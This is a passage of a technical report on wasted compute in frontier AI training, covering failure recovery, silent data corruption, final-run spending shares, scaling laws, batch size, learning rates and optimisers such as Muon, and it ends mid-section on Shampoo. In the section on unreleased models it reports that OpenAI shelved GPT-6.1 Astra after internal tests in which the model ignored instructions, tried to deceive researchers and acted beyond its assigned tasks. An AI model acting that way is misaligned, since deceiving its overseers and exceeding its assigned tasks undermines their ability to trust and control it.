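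ByteDance avoids remote storage for routine recovery. Each machine keeps a checkpoint in its own memory and sends a copy to another machine when the network would otherwise be idle. The second machine is outside the first one's parallel groups, so removing a whole group doesn't destroy both copies. Wan and colleagues found that saving after every training step slowed training by less than 1% in tests on up to 16,384 chips. With such frequent saves, a failure destroys very little work, and most of the remaining loss comes from detecting the failure and restarting.

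Those delays become critical near 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of that size fails every 18 minutes and that a full restart takes 10 minutes. That leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%, before counting repeated work. If the run saved its progress every five minutes, redoing lost work would reduce the figure to about 31%.

Meta's solution restarts only part of the job. In its test, 98,304 chips formed 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the other 11 keep training. Once repaired, the group copies the current model from a healthy group and contributes zeros to the next exchange of adjustments. It then has the same updated model as the rest. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that training would stop completely for only three minutes per failure, which would raise productive time to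 80%.

Both percentages depend heavily on the failure rate. At the rate of Meta's 32,000-chip job, a 98,000-chip cluster would fail about every 51 minutes rather than every 18. Lablup cites another estimate, of one failure every 30 minutes for 100,000 chips. The table applies Meta's calculation to all three failure rates and leaves out redone work.

| Time between failures | Productive time, full restart | Productive time, partial restart |
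|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 88% |
| 51 minutes | 80% | 93% |

The three-minute figure is also somewhat optimistic. In the one full-scale test, training paused for about three minutes when a group failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. The engineers traced 90 seconds of this to a bug and a power-control feature, and they have not yet tested the fixes at full scale. With the pauses they measured and one failure every 18 minutes, about 71% of the time would be productive.

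Dropping a group means some steps train on less data, which could harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested this by training models with three billion active parameters on 256 chips, and found brief fluctuations but no lasting difference. They had to assume the result also holds for much larger models, because repeating the comparison at full scale would be too expensive.

Other designs repair the job while it runs. *PHOENIX* (2026) swaps in a spare machine and restores its state from a checkpoint in memory. *SPARe* (2026) cites a 2015 finding that removing failed machines from a communication group of several hundred takes tens of milliseconds, which suggests that better software could eliminate much of the reconnection time.

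### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a faulty chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Because the chips combine their results at every step, one wrong value can spread to every copy of the model. Checkpoints saved after that contain the error too, so the run may have to restart from an older checkpoint than usual.

In Meta's 32,000-chip job, numerical faults of this kind caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million.

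Ordinary diagnostic tests miss many of these chips, since the fault may appear only with certain data or at certain temperatures. Wan and colleagues report that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds about 70% of them. To find the rest, ByteDance repeats a small version of the training job on groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. The engineers first test six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group containing 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. They then regroup the machines by taking every sixth one, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups. About 1% of failures in ByteDance's large jobs need this procedure, but they take much longer to resolve than most. Resolving an invalid numerical result took 71 minutes on average, compared with a minute and a half for a common GPU software error.

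### Slow machines

A machine that slows down can waste more computing power than one that fails, because the whole run continues at that machine's pace without triggering an alarm. The slowdown lowers MFU but doesn't change productive time, so a run can look very reliable and still waste much of its computing power.

In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much slow operations delayed 3,079 ByteDance training jobs from early 2024, each using at least 128 chips. They recorded how long each operation took, then simulated how quickly the job would have finished if each had taken a typical time for its kind. Slow operations had made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and the worst jobs wasted 45% of their computing power.

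Faulty hardware explained little of this. The main causes were pipeline stages with unequal amounts of work, texts of different lengths, and pauses to clear unused memory. Larger jobs were not slowed more than smaller ones. Most affected jobs were slow at nearly every step. This also points to a lasting imbalance, which engineers can fix in software.

Hardware may matter more in other clusters, since ByteDance had given this one spare network capacity and tuned it carefully. Lablup cites a study of other large clusters in which 59% of jobs with 512 to 1,024 chips had a component that slowed down, and those jobs finished about 35% late on average. In the cluster Lablup studied, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half the exclusions from the main run. Operators kept suspect machines out by giving them small jobs, but this used up the three spares the main run needed for recovery.

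### Chips waiting for work

Chips can also sit idle between jobs or while a job starts up. Meta tracks part of this loss with a measure it calls effective training time, the share of a job's total duration spent training on new data. The measure counts start-up, shutdown, recovery, repeated work and pauses for saving as losses. Meta's engineers, writing for PyTorch, the software framework they use, report that the figure passed 90% by the end of 2025 for offline training across the company. This is an average over many kinds of job, so it doesn't show how Meta's largest language-model runs perform, and it excludes chips that have no job.

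Some other measures of reliability are hard to compare with productive time. The Next Web's *AI training efficiency* includes MFU in goodput, so a run with 95% productive time and 40% MFU would have a goodput of 38%. In promotional material for its power-management software, NVIDIA claims that failures, restarts and checkpointing make 10 of every 100 megawatts supplied to an AI data centre unavailable for AI work. This figure comes from an illustrative budget and describes power rather than chip time.

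A large job cannot start until all the machines it needs are free at once. If the scheduler reserves machines as they become available, they sit idle until the last one is free. If it gives them to smaller jobs in the meantime, the large job waits longer.

Researchers' behaviour can make the shortage worse. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published in October 2026, describes a research institute with thousands of GPUs and about 150 researchers, whose requests at any moment are two to three times the supply. Some researchers ran programs that did nothing, to hold GPUs they might need for urgent debugging. The scheduler ranked jobs by priority, and eventually every running job had high priority. Giving teams their own GPUs didn't work well either, because the GPUs stood idle whenever a team had no experiment ready.

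Ai2 has since replaced the priorities with budgets. Managers decide in advance what share of GPU time each project should get, and the scheduler uses those shares to choose among jobs as they arrive. Projects no longer have their own chips, so a team between experiments has less reason to occupy hardware that another team could use.

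## Experiments, failed runs and models never released

Most of the jobs that compete for a developer's chips test ideas, generate training text or train models that the company never releases. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs account for 10% to 25% of developers' spending on computing for research and development (R&D), and this share is the smallest factor in the chain. With a 10% share, 90% productive time and 40% MFU, a released model is trained with 3.6% of the FLOP that the developer's R&D chips could have performed at their rated speed.

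### Estimating the share

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the cost of three companies' final training runs as a share of the companies' R&D compute spending.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
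| Share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI's figure is less certain because it comes from press reports about investor documents from September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI added $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research to get a total of $5 billion. The documents listed only $1 billion for research because OpenAI was spreading that cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the figure. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would account for 8% of it.

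For most models, the cost of the final run follows from its training compute:

cost = training compute ÷ (rated speed × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 25% MFU, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the H100's rated speed but slower memory and links. At $2 an hour, the run costs $2.2 million. Denain and Wu let MFU range from 15% to 35% for pre-training and the price from $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. Each simulation applies one MFU and one price to every model, so errors in these values don't average out across models. The MFU of reinforcement learning is even less certain. The article's main text gives a range of 5–20%, and the appendix gives 1–10%.

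The formula also has no term for downtime. In Beam's pre-training, only about 13% of the chips' rated capacity went into training the model, which is below the range Denain and Wu assume. Final runs may therefore cost somewhat more than they estimate, though the comparison is imperfect because Beam used newer chips.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the number of FLOP, so it multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by the daily price per GPU. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million, most of the total for all of OpenAI's final runs. With every input at its high value, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the R&D total.

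MiniMax's higher share depends on its video models. Denain and Wu estimate that training one of them, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million (90% interval $5–51 million). Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (interval 6.4–23.5%). This understates the share for its other models, because the spending total still includes video research. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. If video also took a third of the R&D compute, the share for everything else would be about 18%. Z.ai's 12.3% could be too high, since its disclosed spending covers outside computing services but not the hardware it owns.

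All of these are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs and so get fewer FLOP from each chip-hour. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the MFU of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5% of the FLOP. The share of spending is the right input to the chain of factors, which already includes MFU separately.

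### Newer figures

Since then, filings and leaks have revealed much more about how much companies spend on computing than about how they divide it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). R&D compute therefore cost about $8 billion, up from $5 billion, even though its share fell from about three-quarters to half.

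Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Anthropic has since filed to go public, and it reported compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone (Sacra, *Anthropic*). That expense covers more than serving customers, so it cannot be assigned wholly to research or to inference. SpaceX's filing gives a price for capacity that a developer rents out instead of using. It describes agreements under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

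None of these figures isolates final runs, so the estimates for 2024 and 2025 remain the best available. The share of compute used for final runs may have fallen at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more. The size of final runs alone would therefore have given the misleading impression that OpenAI's effort was shrinking.

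Better data would require companies to keep and publish records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log the chip-hours, purpose and model of every job and disclose the totals. They want to make a slowdown in AI development verifiable, but the same logs would also show how much compute went to final runs. One of their sample disclosures, which uses illustrative figures, gives 66% of compute to capabilities research.

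### What the rest of the money buys

Denain and Wu list several kinds of R&D outside the final training run: experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that companies never release. Some of this work contributes directly to the final model. For example, when a developer uses one model to write training text for the next, the new model learns from that text, but the cost of writing it counts as R&D.

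Coding agents are a newer expense. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the agents' work for OpenAI's researchers at the prices customers pay. A company could count that computing as research because of its purpose, or as inference because it runs finished models. If companies choose differently, their R&D totals will be harder to compare.

Developers sometimes train a model and then decide not to release it. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed in late September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal account of internal tests in which the model did not follow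 instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

Epoch AI's method counts a run like this one as exploration, but would have counted it as final if OpenAI had released the model. The share for final runs therefore reflects release decisions as well as efficiency. The compute is not necessarily lost, either. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If the two models share a pre-trained base and differ only in post-training, the pre-training compute still went into a product.

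### How well small runs predict large ones

A final run is too expensive to repeat, so developers test ideas on small models first. How much this costs depends on how large a test has to be before its result holds at full scale.

Small runs predict large ones well when the method stays the same, as in Meta's forecast for Llama 3. Released models have also followed a regular trend. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow related earlier models' benchmark scores to their pre-training compute and found that GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's compute, scored on or above the trend. Because that comparison used finished models, it supports the view that scaling is regular but doesn't test forecasts from small runs.

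Even a good fit leaves some error, which grows the further a developer extrapolates. If a developer's estimate of the exponent in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law is off by 0.001, a forecast over four orders of magnitude of compute will be wrong about the loss by 0.9%, which is equivalent to a 20% difference in compute.

Choosing between two methods is harder, because the developer needs to know how the gap between them changes with scale. Suppose a new optimiser has a compute multiplier of 1.5 at 10²¹ FLOP, and the multiplier shrinks by a tenth with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²² FLOP it is 1.35, which still looks excellent. At 10²⁶ FLOP it is 0.89, so the developer would need 13% more compute than with the old optimiser. The decline between the first two tests is only about twice the 5% difference that Reflection found it could tell apart from random variation. To see the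 trend clearly, the developer has to test at several scales, and each step up takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

The compute needed for those tests limits how many ideas a developer can try. Testing one idea at 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1×10²⁴ FLOP, so testing about 250 ideas this way takes as much compute as the final run in the 100,000-chip example. If tests up to 10²² FLOP were reliable enough, a developer could test about 25,000 ideas with the same compute. Better prediction from small runs would therefore save more compute than most hardware improvements, and would also ease a possible limit on how fast AI systems can automate research.

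Developers also use small runs to choose settings such as the size of each parameter adjustment, then apply rules to transfer those settings to larger models. But other properties may not appear in small models at all. OpenAI's objections to GPT-6.1 Astra came from tests of the trained model, so any earlier, smaller trials had not prevented the problem.

### What experiments return

Spending nine-tenths of the R&D budget outside final runs would be wasteful if the experiments found little. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who said on a podcast that developers experiment because they want to be sure the algorithm is right before they bet on a long and costly run. The article gives xAI's Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens when a developer doesn't get the algorithm right first. xAI pre-trained it on more data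 than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked improvements other companies had found, but xAI's post-training or data could also explain the result.

Efficiency improvements accumulate, so they can make up for the compute used on experiments. Suppose one developer uses 90% of its compute on experiments and triples its training efficiency every year, while a rival with the same amount of compute uses all of it on final runs and never changes its methods. The rival starts with ten times as much effective compute for final runs. After two years, the experimenter has 90% as much as the rival, and after three it has 2.7 times as much.

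Experiment compute is also a reserve for larger training runs. A developer that stopped all other research and used every R&D chip for one final run could increase its training compute up to tenfold, if the chips could work together. A tenfold increase equals about 17 months of growth at the recent fivefold-a-year pace, and is far larger than the 2.8-fold gain from removing every hardware loss in the 100,000-chip example. The developer could do this only once, and its methods would stop improving.

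### Work that rivals repeat

The argument for experiments is weaker if rivals can copy the findings. Denain and Wu reason that companies behind the frontier should need less exploration, because ideas reach them through publications, rumours and the outputs of stronger models. Anthropic, for example, has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. If followers need less exploration, they should devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Much of the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI also disappears when Denain and Wu exclude MiniMax's video models.

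The absolute amounts are clearer evidence of savings from imitation. MiniMax spent about $109 million and Z.ai about $189 million outside their final training runs, compared with $4.5 billion at OpenAI. Both companies released capable language models with less than a twentieth of OpenAI's exploration budget. But their models were also smaller and less advanced than OpenAI's, so it is unclear how much they saved by copying and how much by building less ambitious models.

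Secrecy among the leading companies limits such savings because it leaves rivals to rediscover each other's successful methods and repeat each other's failures. The sizes of their chip fleets give a rough upper limit on this duplication. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which OpenAI had 1.7 million. If all five devoted the same share of their compute to experiments, and the other four only repeated OpenAI's, about 72% of the combined experiment compute would be redundant.

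The real figure must be lower, because the companies also pursue different ideas and would repeat some work even if they published everything. A company that reads about a rival's new optimiser still has to test it with its own data and network design, because separate gains may not combine. Publication would spare it the search and the failed attempts, but not the final large-scale tests, which cost the most per idea.

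## Choosing model size, data quantity and training settings

Before a final run, the developer has to choose the model's size, the amount of training text and settings such as the batch size. A bad choice means the model learns less from the same amount of arithmetic, even though MFU and productive time don't fall.

### The loss formula

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, uses this formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

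L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from seeing too little text. Researchers train many models and choose the five constants that fit the results best. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

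For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.817, 0.081 and 0.075. More compute can reduce only the last two.

With a fixed budget C = 6ND, a larger model means less text. At the best split, making the model 1% larger and the text 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Substituting D = C/6N and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

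With the constants above, N grows as C^0.51 and D as C^0.49. With a hundred times more compute, the model should therefore be about ten times larger and train on about ten times more text. For 5.76×10²³ FLOP, the formulas give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens.

### How models became too large

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had instead found that the best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text. Developers built very large models and barely increased the amount of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, about one token for every two parameters.

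DeepMind's researchers then trained more than 400 models and calculated that Gopher was about four times too large for its compute budget. To test this, they used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and needed about a quarter as much compute to run.

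The Chinchilla paper attributes the 2020 error partly to how Kaplan and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter adjustment and normally falls during a run. They used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length, so measurements taken partway through understated how well a model could do with less text. Later research, summarised in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also attributes the error to the small size of the test models and to a parameter count that left out the table converting tokens into numbers. That table makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a big one.

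The Chinchilla paper contains an error in one of its three estimates of the best way to split compute between model size and training data. The estimate based on the loss formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two supported about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a published graph and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants less accurate. Their constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two estimates.

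That ratio has held up well on the original data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the Chinchilla paper's stated model sizes differed by up to 15% from the sizes its design details implied. Correcting them left the ratio near 20. But adding a fixed number of parameters to every model, a change similar to the counting problem in the 2020 work, altered how the ratio varied with compute.

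### What the wrong size costs

The revised constants can be used to calculate how much compute a poor choice of model size wastes. For the best model at Gopher's compute budget, the reducible loss is 0.157, of which 0.0806 depends on model size and 0.0766 on the amount of training text. In a model four times larger, the first term is only 0.050, so the second can rise to 0.107 without changing the loss. With four times the parameters and 40% of the text, the larger model needs 1.59 times the compute to reach the same loss.

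| Model size, relative to the best size for a given loss | Text needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.40 times | 1.59 times |
| 2 times | 0.57 times | 1.15 times |
| Best size | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 2.5 times | 1.26 times |
| A quarter | 18 times | 4.5 times |

These factors are the same at every scale, because the two reducible terms always have the same ratio at the optimum.

Gopher's case was worse than the first row. The model was four times too large for its compute budget, so it was trained on only about a quarter of the text it should have had. By the formula, a well-proportioned model could have reached the same loss with about half the compute. Small errors matter much less: at a fixed budget, using twice the best number of tokens per parameter wastes only about 4% of the compute. It therefore makes little difference whether the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter or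 the 40 that Meta found for Llama 3.

Following the 2020 rule wasted a larger share of compute as budgets grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that switching to the Chinchilla rule made training 3.7 times more compute-efficient at 1.3×10²² FLOP, and counts the switch as one of two scale-dependent improvements that account for most of the historical progress it measures. But the calculation uses the original Chinchilla constants. With the revised ones, the factor is about 2.3.

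The formula itself is least reliable when a model is very large or very small for its amount of text. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that extra parameters help more when there is also more text, which a simple sum of separate terms can't represent. They added one exponent:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

In one set of 404 runs, each using at most about 4×10²¹ FLOP, the two formulas fitted the middle of the range well but predicted very different optimal ratios of tokens to parameters for larger budgets. At 2×10²⁵ FLOP, the older formula gave about 380 tokens per parameter, and the new one 20 to 40. The best ratio fell with compute in this dataset but rose in Meta's own, so neither trend is general. Videau and colleagues also warn that badly tuned training settings can shift the apparent optimum, as the learning-rate schedule may have done in 2020.

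The new formula also needs less compute for test runs. It was fitted only to small models trained on varying amounts of text and to short runs with varying model sizes, yet it predicted the larger runs about as well as the old formula did with ten times as much test compute.

### Why developers train far beyond the optimum

The Chinchilla rule leaves out the compute that a model uses after release. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, include it and minimise the total for a given loss:

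total compute = 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

A half-size model takes 26% more compute to train but half as much to run. By the formula, it uses less compute overall once users have processed about 1.6 times as many tokens as the best-size model would have trained on. In one example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and expects to process 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text instead reduces total compute by 28%.

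Llama 3 8B takes this much further, with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. With the revised constants, a model with 34 billion parameters could have reached the same loss on about 640 billion tokens, using less than a fifth of the training compute. But the larger model would need four times as much compute to process each token, so Llama 3 8B uses less compute overall after about 11 trillion tokens of use. These numbers are rough because the constants come from different data and older models.

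Small models keep improving when trained this long. Sardana and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. But it fell more slowly than predicted by formulas fitted to ordinary token-to-parameter ratios, so a very small model needs more training to reach a given loss than those formulas suggest.

The case for small models is stronger when a model attempts each problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model solves a problem half the time and a 7-billion-parameter model solves it 20% of the time. With the compute the large model uses for one attempt, the small model can make ten, which give it an 89% chance of at least one success.

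In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) included repeated attempts at a problem in the budget and found that the best models were much smaller, and trained for much longer, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. They trained such models and confirmed the advantage, which remained after fine-tuning. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters and were tested on simple tasks. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which helps users only if they can identify the correct attempt, for example by running tests on code.

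Training compute alone is therefore a poor measure of waste. A developer that uses four times the minimum compute for training may save more than that after release, and also during reinforcement learning, when the model must generate huge numbers of attempts.

### Batch size

Larger batches reduce the number of steps because they give a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues describe the trade-off between steps and compute with a relation that leads to two simple formulas for reaching a given loss with batch size B and critical batch size B_crit:

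compute = minimum compute × (1 + B/B_crit)

steps = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit/B)

At a tenth of the critical batch size, a run uses 10% more than the minimum compute but takes 11 times the minimum number of steps. At the critical batch size, compute and steps are both twice their minimum. At four times the critical batch size, the run uses five times the minimum compute and takes 1.25 times the minimum number of steps.

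Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size doubled for every 13% fall in loss, so a batch size that is wasteful early in a run can be efficient later. DeepMind doubled Chinchilla's batch size from 1.5 to 3 million tokens midway through training.

The batch size that is best for learning may be too small to use the hardware efficiently. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) estimates a best batch of only about 1.6 million tokens for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Spread over 1,024 chips, that is about 1,600 tokens per chip, which may be too few to use each chip fully. A developer may then prefer a larger batch that needs more FLOP but runs at a higher MFU. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) adds batch size and the number of steps to the loss formula, so a developer can estimate how much departing from the best batch would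 raise the loss.

Very small batches can also harm the model if the other settings stay the same. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) reports that when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained further at a fixed learning rate, batch sizes of 256 and 1,600 both gave lower test scores than a size in between. The small batch made the weight updates too noisy, and the large one left too few of them. A lower learning rate might have reversed some of the drop in score from the small batch, since smaller batches generally need smaller updates.

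### Learning rates and schedules

Training is slow if the learning rate is too low, but if the rate is too high, the adjustments overshoot and the loss can grow until the run fails. Developers usually raise the rate gradually at the start, a phase called warm-up, and lower it later so the model can settle.

Some schedules lower the learning rate in a straight line and others along a cosine curve. The Chinchilla paper found that the final loss was lowest when the decline lasted about as long as the run, so the developer has to decide the length in advance. A warmup–stable–decay schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end, so the developer can decide later when to stop. The shape seems to matter little, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found negligible differences in efficiency between common schedules in small-scale tests.

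The best peak learning rate depends on almost every other training choice. In the OpenEuroLLM experiments, it fell as the model or the amount of text grew at a fixed batch size, and it rose with batch size. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) shows that the best rate can instead rise with more text if the batch size grows too. It also shows that many combinations of settings are nearly optimal when the developer tunes them together.

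### Carrying settings to larger models

The best-known way to carry settings from small test runs to a large model is μP, short for maximal update parametrisation. In a wider layer, each output adds up more inputs, so the same small change to every parameter has a larger combined effect. μP adjusts each layer's starting values and learning rate so that one training step changes the outputs by a similar amount at any width. With Adam-type optimisers, for example, a developer who makes the main layers eight times wider divides their learning rate by eight. They can then tune a narrow model and reuse the settings on a wide one, though changes in batch size or training length still need separate rules.

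Developers can also measure the best settings on several small models and extrapolate to larger ones. In the continued pre-training study, this took 92% less compute than testing nine combinations on the 8-billion-parameter model itself, and 73% less for a mixture-of-experts model. *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that rules extrapolated this way still work when developers train models far beyond the optimum.

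The extrapolations are not very precise. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives a predicted learning rate of 5.1×10⁻⁴ for batches of 33 million tokens. A formula from the developers of another model, Laguna, gave about 3.2×10⁻⁴ after a rough correction for the difference in schedules. The predicted learning rate also depended strongly on the text used to measure the loss.

Some problems appear only in large models. Foreman, of Argonne National Laboratory, describes an 80-billion-parameter model whose training failed within 14 steps with each of three optimisers, although models with 2 and 20 billion parameters had trained successfully. One failed attempt used about 6,100 machine-hours. Foreman blames the limits of 16-bit numbers in the model's wide layers, and recommends a longer warm-up and a cap on the size of adjustments to the weights.

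Poor transfer can also mislead researchers about which method is better. With a batch size of 48, a new optimiser called mano reached a lower loss than the standard AdamW on the 2-billion-parameter model (3.63 against 3.80). With a batch size of 384, mano had the higher loss (2.88 against 2.71), but it was still using the learning rate tuned for the smaller batch.

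## Better optimisers and architectures

The optimiser and architecture limit how fast a model learns, even when the training settings are well chosen. Researchers have improved both, and the compute multipliers they report for single changes are mostly between 1.1 and 3. Many of these multipliers come from tests on small models, and some shrink when other researchers repeat the test or train a larger model.

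### How AdamW sets each step

The backward pass finds each parameter's effect on the loss, called its gradient. The simplest optimiser would multiply the gradient by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameter. But some gradients are thousands of times larger than others, so no single learning rate suits them all. AdamW, the standard choice for nearly a decade, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

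m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the parameter w:

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly old gradients fade from the averages, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly so that none grows too large.

Dividing by √v cancels the size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001, a parameter moves by 0.001 per step whether its gradient is steady at 0.01 or 0.0001. If the gradient instead flips between +0.01 and −0.01, m stays close to zero while √v stays near 0.01, so with β₁ at 0.9 the parameter moves only about 5% as far per step.

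AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most of them belong to matrices whose entries work together.

### How Muon changes the update

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices. It keeps a running average M of each matrix's gradients, called momentum, as AdamW does with m. Any such matrix can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

This splits the update into separate directions, each linking one pattern in a layer's inputs to one pattern in its outputs. The singular values in Σ give the strength of each direction. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest, so an update proportional to M would mostly repeat the same few changes. Muon instead uses an orthogonalised update, approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but gives them all about the same strength.

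Computing U and V exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications, which chips do well. It scales M down to get a starting matrix X, then repeats this calculation, known as a Newton–Schulz iteration, five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Each round changes a singular value x to ax + bx³ + cx⁵ and leaves the directions alone. The table follows three singular values of one matrix.

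| Round | Strong direction | Weaker direction | Very weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The strongest direction began 90 times as strong as the weakest, and after five rounds the two were nearly equal. The values don't settle at exactly one, but this seems to matter little. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that ten rounds gave a more accurate result than five but did not produce a better model.

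Liu and colleagues at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also checked whether Muon spreads learning as intended. They trained the same model with each optimiser and measured how evenly strength was distributed across the directions of each trained matrix. The distribution was more even with Muon in over 90% of the matrices.

Muon stores one running average per parameter instead of the two that AdamW stores. This saves about 4 of the 16 gigabytes that Foreman counts per billion parameters. Developers still use AdamW for the parameters that Muon doesn't suit, such as the table that converts tokens into numbers.

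### Shampoo and SOAP

Two related optimisers also use the matrix structure. Shampoo keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, where G is the matrix of gradients. These averages, L and R, record how the gradients in different rows and columns vary together. Shampoo's update is

L^(−1/4) × G × R^(−1/4)

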